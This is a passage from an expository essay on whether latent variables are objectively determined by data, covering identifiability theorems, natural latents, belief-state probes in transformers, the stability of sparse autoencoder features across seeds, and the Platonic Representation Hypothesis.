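Interventions can help even when they change only averages, if we also assume that each one affects few latents. Suppose that reading lessons raise v by 1 and arithmetic lessons raise n by 1. Reading lessons then raise g by 0.71 and lower l by 0.71, while arithmetic lessons raise both. Only v and n give a description in which each type of lesson changes a single ability. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this idea to biology, where experimenters alter cells in many ways and look for a set of latents in which each alteration changes only a few.

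But the answer depends on which interventions are available. Coaching in exam technique might raise v and n equally, which changes only g. Moving an hour a week from reading to arithmetic might lower v and raise n by the same amount, which changes only l. A researcher who could make only these two interventions would conclude that general ability and the leaning towards numbers were the basic traits. Spirtes raised the same difficulty about real interventions, which don't necessarily change our preferred variables one at a time.

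Sparsity can also apply to the decoder. Suppose verbal ability affects only a reading test and numerical ability affects only an arithmetic test. If we rotate these latents by 45 degrees, each new latent affects both tests. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that assumptions about which latents influence which observations can remove the rotation problem, even for Gaussian latents. For nonlinear decoders, the full result also requires that one can calculate the latents from the observations. Without that requirement, the sparsity condition removes only the rotations and leaves other ambiguities. The sparsity assumption fails if each real factor affects every observation. For example, verbal ability would affect both tests if the arithmetic test consisted of long word problems.

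A restriction on the decoder can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues mention requiring the decoder to preserve all small distances and angles. When there are as many latent variables as observed variables, the only smooth functions that do this are rotations, reflections and shifts, so the requirement would exclude every nonlinear decoder.

All of these results make latents objective relative to a choice. The modeller chooses to record the school, to rely on the order of the days, or to assume that each lesson affects only one ability, and the data then determine the latents up to the changes that this choice still allows. Data can sometimes refute such an assumption, for instance by showing that no pair of latents is independent in every school. But in the original population with Gaussian abilities, v and n pass every test that g and l pass, so the reason for preferring one pair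 must come from outside the data.

### Nearly the same predictions

Identifiability theorems usually assume that two models give exactly the same probabilities, which trained networks never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask whether models that give almost the same probabilities must have similar representations. They study a large family that includes GPT-style language models and ordinary image classifiers. A network in this family turns an input x into a vector f(x), has another vector g(y) for each possible output y, and calculates

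p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and the sum runs over all outputs y′.

If two such models give identical probabilities, and their vectors vary in every available direction, then a single invertible matrix A relates their representations:

f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x.

This result does not assume that the latents are independent. However, the matrix can rotate the vector and also stretch and mix its entries, so the result gives people who read features out of a trained network no reason to treat any single entry as special.

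The result can fail when the two models' probabilities are close but not equal. Nielsen and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average penalty for using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. They prove that this divergence can be as small as we like even when no linear transformation relates the two representations. For example, one model might group the images for each label into a cluster and arrange the clusters in a circle, while a second model arranges the same clusters in a different order. If both models are almost certain of every label, their probabilities are nearly identical, because every wrong label gets a probability near zero. Changing the probability that a photograph of a cat shows a truck from one in a million to one in a billion hardly affects the divergence, but it does affect where the clusters lie.

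In their simulation of this construction, lengthening the output vectors reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of linear similarity between the representations, which would be 1 for a perfect match, never rose above 0.001. If every training image has one correct label, two models can also come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on the training data and still have entirely different representations.

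Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks performed about equally well (test losses of 1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is a weaker case than the theorem describes, because the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't small. The networks also had to represent ten classes using vectors with only two entries, and larger vectors would allow more clusters to be neighbours.

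A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so a difference between one in a million and one in a billion counts. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in the representation vector. Since the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for a vector with 1,000 entries. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply.

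In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks produced more similar probabilities and representations. This agreement is evidence of robustness, but the theorem about exact equality can't explain it. The more likely cause is an inductive bias that favours certain solutions as networks get wider.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one modeller can be sure that a latent in their model is also present, perhaps in a different form, in every other modeller's description. This is a different question from when the data determine all of a model's latents.

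Suppose a factory prints tickets in pairs. Both tickets in a pair carry the same batch number, and each also has its own random code. The batch number has two properties that Wentworth and Lorell require of a natural latent. The first is mediation: once we know the batch number, one ticket tells us nothing more about the other. The second is redundancy: either ticket alone reveals the batch number. For two parts of the world X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, the conditions are

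X₁ ⊥ X₂ | Λ and H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Suppose Alice and Bob each build a model of the tickets. Alice uses the batch number as her latent, and Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation, such as the batch number together with the weather on the day of printing, or the entire first ticket. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any such latent Bob chooses must determine Alice's.

Alice can read her latent from either ticket. Once we know Bob's latent, the tickets are independent, so her two readings are too. But the readings always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

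Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either the first ticket or the second as his latent. To be certain that her latent is a function of his in both cases, Alice must be able to work out her latent from either ticket alone, which is the redundancy condition. So only natural latents have this guarantee, unless we restrict Bob's choice of latent further.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations, that they divide the observations into the same two parts, and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some value can be determined from either part alone and the two parts are independent given that value.

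Real cases are rarely exact, so an approximate version matters more. Suppose Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely for a coin, then tosses it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. Redundancy is imperfect, because one batch reveals the bias only to within a few percentage points. But either batch almost always shows which side the coin favours. If we see only the second batch, our uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first averages 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

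If a latent satisfies mediation with an error of ε₁ bits, and another satisfies redundancy with an error of ε₂ bits, then the first determines the second to within

ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

For Carol's coin this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Anyone whose latent makes the two batches independent can therefore tell, with very little uncertainty, which side came up more often in the first batch.

The favoured side isn't a natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and a yes-or-no fact can account for at most 1. The bias rounded to, say, the nearest tenth is a better candidate. Coarser rounding makes the rounded bias easier to recover from one batch, but leaves the batches more dependent on each other once it is known. Finer rounding does the opposite. Longer batches allow finer rounding, but the trade-off remains, so the coin has a natural latent only in a rough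 sense.

The theorem also doesn't solve the rotation problem. Alice's natural latent might be the pair (v, n) and Bob's might be (g, l), where each pair determines the other, as the theorem requires. But Alice's word for verbal ability could still have no equivalent among Bob's words. The theorem guarantees only that the two modellers share a partition, which they may describe in different coordinates.

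### Is the world full of natural latents?

Wentworth also defends a much broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the physical world is full of latents like these, many ordinary human concepts correspond to them, and very different minds will tend to find the same ones. The theorem doesn't imply any of this, because it covers only what follows if a natural latent exists.

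Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to think that minds share concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. Researchers have found patterns inside neural networks that seem to match human concepts, and have combined parts of separately trained networks with some success. Natural latents should also be useful to a limited mind. A natural latent takes little memory because it contains no more information than any other latent that satisfies mediation, and a mind that misses some of its inputs can recover it from the rest.

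Their main physical example is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of it gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in a distant one.

Critics can accept the mathematics and still doubt that the important variables in science generally meet its conditions. Even the gas meets them only in equilibrium. Its entropy also depends on which macroscopic variables somebody has chosen, as Jaynes argued. In an ideal gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a box of light has no molecules, so temperature doesn't correspond to the same microscopic property in every system.

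Changes of theory in physics also suggest that an observer who worked at another scale, with other instruments, might settle on quite different latents. In Newtonian physics, the mass of a system is the sum of the masses of its parts, but in relativity a system's rest mass generally differs from the sum of its parts' rest masses, so a concept may survive only as an approximation. Near the bright edges where light rays bunch together, ray theory predicts infinite brightness, and physicists need concepts from both ray and wave theory to describe what happens. Today's networks may learn similar latents mainly because they are trained on the same human records.

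Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. A natural latent requires only agreement between the chunks of a particular gas, so temperature can have different microscopic bases in different materials. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to changes of theory only where the older theory predicted correctly, and the theorem's approximate form allows for concepts that match imperfectly. Defenders can also reply that networks trained on narrow data differ because the data are narrow, and that broader data would make them converge. That is a prediction about future experiments, which the theorem neither supports nor contradicts.

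The hardest objection to answer is that natural latents depend on the choice of parts. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system in which one quantity hardly changes over some period T while everything else gets scrambled. That quantity is an approximate natural latent between the state now and the state T later. The amount of each gas in a cold jar of hydrogen and oxygen would qualify over an hour, but not over a period long enough for the gases to react. The latent therefore depends on the time scale, as Schulman and Gaveau's grains did. Temperature is a good example because almost any division of a gas into large chunks leads to it, and the hypothesis depends on many other concepts being like temperature in this respect.

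## Features read out of trained networks

Theorems about identifiability concern what the data could determine in principle. Researchers can also look for particular latents in a trained network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. They can judge their findings much more easily when they already know the right answer, so some of the clearest results come from networks trained on the output of small artificial machines.

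### When the hidden states are known

Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and uncountably many causal states. It outputs A, B or C at every step. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, studied a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the letter for the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

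An observer who sees only the letters can at best calculate a belief state, the set of probabilities for the hidden states. (The term doesn't imply that anything has beliefs in the ordinary sense.) If η is the belief state before the letter x appears, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while printing x. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the bottom line is just the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

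| Letters seen so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The belief states for all possible strings of letters form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

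Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter from Mess3. They didn't give it the hidden states. For each input, they recorded the 64 activations in the final layer as a vector a, calculated the correct belief state b, and used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c such that

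b ≈ Wa + c.

A fitted map like this is called a linear probe. A plot of its output showed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the probe's probabilities were typically off by about 0.02.

The probe is a regression with 64 inputs, which might be flexible enough to produce the fractal by itself. Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and found a similar error on the other 80 per cent. They also shuffled the belief states among the letter sequences, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the letters. The probe then put every point at the centre of the triangle. Earlier in training, the fractal was blurred. These checks make it very unlikely that the pattern came from the probe or from the network's layout.

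Mess3 can't show whether the network represents more than it needs to predict the next letter, because anyone who knows the next-letter probabilities can work out the belief state from them. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process, which outputs two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and then starts again. For an observer who knows where the cycle begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. But the two possible first bits produce different belief states, because the third bit depends on the first. In the trained network, distances between representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that it would need only later.

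Shai and colleagues connect this to the theory of causal states. The relevant theorem applies most directly to recurrent networks, which carry a single summary forward from step to step. They say its implications for transformers are much less obvious. In the second process, no single layer contained the belief states. The probe recovered them only from the activations of all the layers combined, which also gave it more inputs.

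A successful linear probe shows that a network's activations contain some information in a form that is easy to extract. It doesn't show that the network uses the information, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network updates its belief states by Bayes's rule. The task also doesn't require a linear representation of the belief states. A transformer built by hand solves the second process perfectly without one, and a linear probe would fail on it.

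The researcher also chooses the hidden states. Many hidden Markov models can generate the same letters, so Shai and colleagues argue that one should look for the states of a minimal model. Even with a minimal model, the regression would succeed just as well if we replaced the three probabilities with any invertible linear mixture of them, since a different W would compensate. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how the points are arranged, but we choose the axes for describing them, much as the two psychologists did with their rotated abilities.

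Farrugia-Roberts got similar results from 16 transformers trained on Mess3 for ten million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had trained theirs. The fractal kept getting sharper as the predictions improved. In a single run of 100 million steps, however, the representation's distance from the correct belief states fell, then rose again and began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't calculate those belief states exactly, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on a nearby approximation and came closest to the exact answer on the way. A simple model of this idea reproduces the shape of the curve but not its values. If the suggestion is right, the data roughly determine the final representation, and the network's architecture affects the details.

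### Several machines at once

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended these experiments to groups of interacting agents. Each agent is a small machine with a hidden memory, and its outputs serve as inputs to the other agents. A transformer trained on all their outputs could keep one belief state for the whole group or a separate one for each agent. In one experiment, each agent had nine combinations of memory and action, so a joint belief state for N agents would require 9ᴺ − 1 numbers, while separate ones would require 8N. For five agents, that is 59,048 numbers for the joint state and 40 for the separate ones.

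The transformers kept the belief states separate. For groups of three to five agents, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the activations was within one of the number predicted for separate belief states. For a pair of agents, linear probes recovered both belief states with an R² of at least 0.992.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these representations. They replaced only the part of the activations that encoded one agent's belief state with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones for the new belief state. Swapping activations is much stronger evidence than a probe, because it changes what the network does. However, swapping did not work well for every process they tried.

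In another experiment, they hid one agent's actions from the data. The machines did not change, but an ideal observer of the reduced record needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because the agents' belief states no longer separate. The transformers also needed more dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation, on average 27 with the reduced record compared with 16 with the full one, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. Recording less therefore made the learned representation more complicated, just as replacing the dial with a detector increased the memory needed to predict a two-state machine.

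Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of data streams can be described as the output of two agents in a feedback loop. The existence of such a description is therefore no evidence about the source of the data, and it does not show that the network recovered the true number of agents. A process may also have several such descriptions, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer will tend to learn.

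### Sparse autoencoders

According to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), there are no correct labels for the hidden variables behind natural text, so researchers who find a triangle in a language model's activations can't yet confirm that it represents a belief state. They need a method that proposes features from the activations alone.

Single neurons turned out to be poor candidates, because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, f₁ to fₘ, most of which are zero for any given input. These numbers are its latents. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

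x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b,

where each latent i has its own fixed direction dᵢ, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents become active or their values get larger, and λ determines how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The popular TopK version has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary size. The researcher chooses all of these settings, as well as which layer to study and which text to run through the network.

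The latents don't come with names, so a researcher, or more often another language model, looks at the passages that activate a latent most strongly and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a model uses it to guess which other passages activate the latent. Researchers have found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, for Hebrew script and for sycophantic phrases.

These examples raised hopes that a big enough dictionary would list a network's real features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define such a list as unique, complete (no features missing) and atomic (no feature made up of others).

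### Testing the dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the learned features are unique by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Because latents have no fixed order, they used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two autoencoders to maximise average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

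Autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents, they shared 42 per cent. Two latents counted as shared even if their directions were 45 degrees apart, so an especially strict test doesn't explain the low overlap. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

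Many of the latents found in only one of the two autoencoders were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

Longer training made the autoencoders more alike, but larger dictionaries made them less alike. If larger dictionaries came closer to a complete list of features, one would expect them to make the autoencoders more alike. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

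Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes, a method they call stitching. If a latent from a larger autoencoder improves a smaller one's reconstruction, it must carry information that the smaller one lacks. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller one probably had that information already and now counts it twice. They used eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. Small autoencoders are therefore incomplete, and each larger size they stitched in added new information.

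Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can merge simple features into combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine latents could learn one for each combination and describe the same picture with a single "blue square" latent. Its reconstruction is no better, but its sparsity penalty is lower, so training favours the combinations even though colour and shape are the simpler features.

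They looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder used 2,304 latents to describe 49,152 directions, with about four latents for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that they labelled scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

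This shows that many latents are not atomic in the sense that Leask and colleagues intend, but it is weaker evidence about how the network works. The meta-autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. It is also trained to be sparse, so it will tend to split directions into parts whether or not the network uses those parts. The network may use Einstein as a single item in some calculations and as a scientist in others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

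### What each autoencoder takes for granted

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its type as well as its size. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* what several common designs assume about how a network arranges its concepts.

Each latent in a ReLU autoencoder, which sets negative values to zero, is active on one side of a flat boundary. This is also true of a JumpReLU autoencoder, where each latent must exceed a threshold to be active. Suppose a network arranges words for temperature along a line, from cold through mild to hot. One flat boundary can separate "hot" from the other two, and another can separate "cold", but no single boundary can separate "mild" from both. Neither type of autoencoder could therefore have a latent for "mild" alone, even if the network treated it as a distinct concept.

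In a TopK autoencoder, a latent is active only if it is among the k largest, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape. This design works best when concepts lie at different angles from each other. But k is the same for every input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions, and concepts in language models don't seem to. Researchers have found single directions for some concepts, such as truth, while the days of the week form a circle, which takes two dimensions.

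Hindupur and colleagues confirmed in experiments that autoencoders miss concepts that don't fit these assumptions. They built a new type of autoencoder, SpaDE, that allows for both complications, and it found concepts that the others had missed. They compared their argument to Locatello and colleagues' theorem that no method can recover independent latents without further assumptions. An autoencoder makes such assumptions, and it succeeds to the extent that those assumptions match the network.

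Even a concept that an autoencoder captures fully may have more than one description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. For the circle of weekdays, the first kind could use a few directions that span the circle's plane, and the second could use points placed around the circle. Both could describe the circle well, but perhaps only the second would include something we could label "Tuesday".

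*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests these tools on transformers trained on random processes with known rules, so their output can be checked against the right answer. It divides the activations into groups to try to recover how the process moves from state to state. Adding a sparse autoencoder did not improve the results, but the paper tried only one, with fixed settings, so a better-suited one might have helped.

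### Does splitting come from the data?

A latent in a small autoencoder often splits into several more specific ones in a larger autoencoder, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which a latent for text in base64, a code for writing data as ordinary characters, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting looks like a defect if a network has a fixed list of features, but it would make sense if the data have structure at every level of detail.

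In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) models such data mathematically as a grid with a great many dimensions. Each site on the grid is a possible input and is filled at random with probability p. Neighbouring filled sites belong to the same cluster, which represents inputs that call for the same behaviour, such as continuing a passage of French or completing a line of computer code. Physicists study grids like this in percolation theory. All the clusters are finite if p is below a critical value, but one enormous cluster dominates if p is above it.

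Close to the critical value, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2), so clusters that are ten times as large are about 300 times as rare. The large clusters are also fractals, containing smaller clusters that contain still smaller ones. If a network's features follow this structure, a small dictionary has room only for the largest clusters. Enlarging the dictionary adds rare clusters and divides the common ones further, and it is never complete at any size. The user's choice of dictionary size determines how finely the clusters are divided, but not where the divisions fall.

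The features in Brill's model are objective relative to a choice of input format and task. The format depends on sensors and preprocessing, and the task determines which differences between inputs matter. Brill compares this to Shalizi and Moore's account of macrostates and doesn't claim that the clusters exist independently of any modeller.

The model is broadly consistent with feature splitting, but nobody has used it to predict how particular latents will split. It implies that a feature describing variation within a cluster should usually take four dimensions, but the circles for weekdays and months take two. It also assumes that real data fill a grid at random, which is a large simplification.

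Latents can also split when there is no hierarchy in the data. Neither colour nor shape is a subcategory of the other, but the sparsity penalty alone can split a "blue" latent into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle". Leask and colleagues also found latents in large autoencoders that closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, which looks more like latents combining than one dividing. Both processes probably occur. A researcher can't tell from a split alone whether the data or the penalty caused it.

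### What reappears from run to run

When a latent fails to reappear in a new autoencoder, Paulo and Belrose's results don't show whether the information is lost or represented by different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with different seeds and 16,384 latents each. For each latent, they counted how many of the other autoencoders had a latent pointing in a similar direction.

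On average, a latent reappeared about 75 per cent of the time. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, but the dictionaries were smaller, the language model was different, and the test required only the decoder directions to match. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

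Removing some of the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. In descriptions of unstable latents, the word "substring" appeared 39 per cent of the time and "phrase" 4 per cent, compared with 11 per cent and 32 per cent for stable latents. Unstable latents mostly respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters.

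A control experiment gives some support to the view that the stable latents are the network's own units. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and almost all of the stability disappeared. Stable latents therefore reflect something the network acquired in training. But the descriptions still scored well on the random network, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a network has learned a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Heap and colleagues. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, which allows an autoencoder to find a latent for that word.

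However, the 96 runs used the same activations in the same order and the same type of autoencoder, so they shared any bias these introduced. Wimsatt's warning about illusory robustness therefore applies. Gerasimov and colleagues compared different types of autoencoder and found that stability and accuracy do not always go together.

| Autoencoder | Average number of active latents | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
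|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU type gives the most consistent latents but the least accurate reconstruction. If a latent counted as one of the network's units just because it reappears, we would have to prefer the dictionary that captures less of what the network represents. More training doesn't make all TopK latents stable, since the share of unstable ones levelled off at about 8 per cent.

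The unstable latents also fit a different interpretation, in which all the autoencoders find the same space but use different axes for it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost every time. Their latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was largely recoverable. This is the rotation problem again, but confined to one part of the dictionary, where the axes depend on the seed.

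In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also occupied much the same subspace. But that subspace is far larger than a plane, with around 60 per cent as many dimensions as the activation space by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents. Two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal anyway, so the evidence for a shared space is much weaker in GPT-2 than in the artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some of the unstable latents may have other causes.

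Paulo and Belrose call the latents a useful decomposition. This description explains the effects of dictionary size and autoencoder type well, since the user chooses both. It doesn't explain why about half of the TopK latents reappear under nearly every seed, because usefulness to a researcher doesn't influence training. Those latents seem better described as objective relative to the network, the layer, the text and the autoencoder's design. For the unstable latents, at most the space they span is objective in this sense.

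Combining several runs can reduce the influence of the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Some of their latents became less stable during that training, which suggests that directions that vary from run to run still help with reconstruction.

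## Whether different networks converge on the same representation

Autoencoders trained with different seeds may find the same features in one network, but this does not show that a second network would represent the same data in a similar way. If networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data, all had the same representation, that might be evidence that the world had determined it. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how similar the representations of large networks are and what the similarity would prove.

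### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and different types of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real things cast on a wall. A photograph and a sentence about the same event are like two shadows of it, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will increasingly represent the event itself.

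Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on the same representation as they grow. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so a network trained on many tasks has fewer it could learn. A larger network can also come closer to the best representation, but this assumes that a single best one exists, which is much of what their hypothesis is supposed to establish. Finally, networks tend to learn simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this bias gets stronger with size, which should keep large networks from developing needlessly complicated representations of their own. This third reason explains agreement by a bias in the networks, and that bias leads to the truth only if the world is simple too.

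There is some evidence that different networks learn similar representations. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a simple fitted layer in between. The combined network still performed well, even when the two original networks had learned from different collections of photographs. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weak models varied more.

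### Comparing neighbours and comparing distances

To compare two networks' representations, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. They can't compare the networks' vectors entry by entry, because the vectors may have different lengths and the third entry of one need not correspond to the third entry of the other.

One measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs whose vectors lie closest to that of input i in network A, and N_B(i) the same for network B. Then

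overlap = (1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where the sum runs over all the inputs. It is 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both networks, and 0 if no input has any neighbour in common.

The other main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Subtract the average vector from every vector in network A, and let K_A(i, j) be the dot product of the results for inputs i and j. Then

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²),

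where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 only if all the distances in one network match those in the other, apart from an overall scale.

Suppose two networks represent six words by a single number each.

| | cat | dog | car | bus | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

In both networks, the nearest word to "cat" is "dog", the nearest to "car" is "bus" and the nearest to "apple" is "pear", so their nearest-neighbour overlap for k = 1 is 1. But network A puts vehicles between animals and fruit, whereas network B puts fruit in the middle, and their CKA is only 0.25. The overlap also depends on k. With k = 2, it drops to 0.5, as the second neighbour of "cat" is "car" in one network and "apple" in the other.

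Rotating a representation changes neither measure, so two networks could have perfect scores and still differ like the two psychologists, who agreed about everybody's position but not about which abilities to use as axes.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by giving Wikipedia captions to the language models and the matching pictures to the vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that they also tried CKA and found only "a very weak trend".

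### Why one world might produce one representation

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some networks, called contrastive learners, train by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. The argument uses a quantity called pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a | b) / P(a)],

where P(a) is the share of all events that are of type a, and P(a | b) is a's share among the events close to b. If thunder makes up 1 per cent of all events but 32 per cent of those close to lightning, the PMI of thunder and lightning is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. For a certain family of contrastive learners, the best possible representation is one in which the dot product of two vectors equals the PMI of the observations, plus a constant.

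Suppose a camera takes a different picture of every type of event and a diarist writes a different sentence for each. The pictures of thunder and lightning then have a PMI of 5 bits, and so do the sentences about them. A network trained only on the pictures and one trained only on the diary will end up with the same table of similarities.

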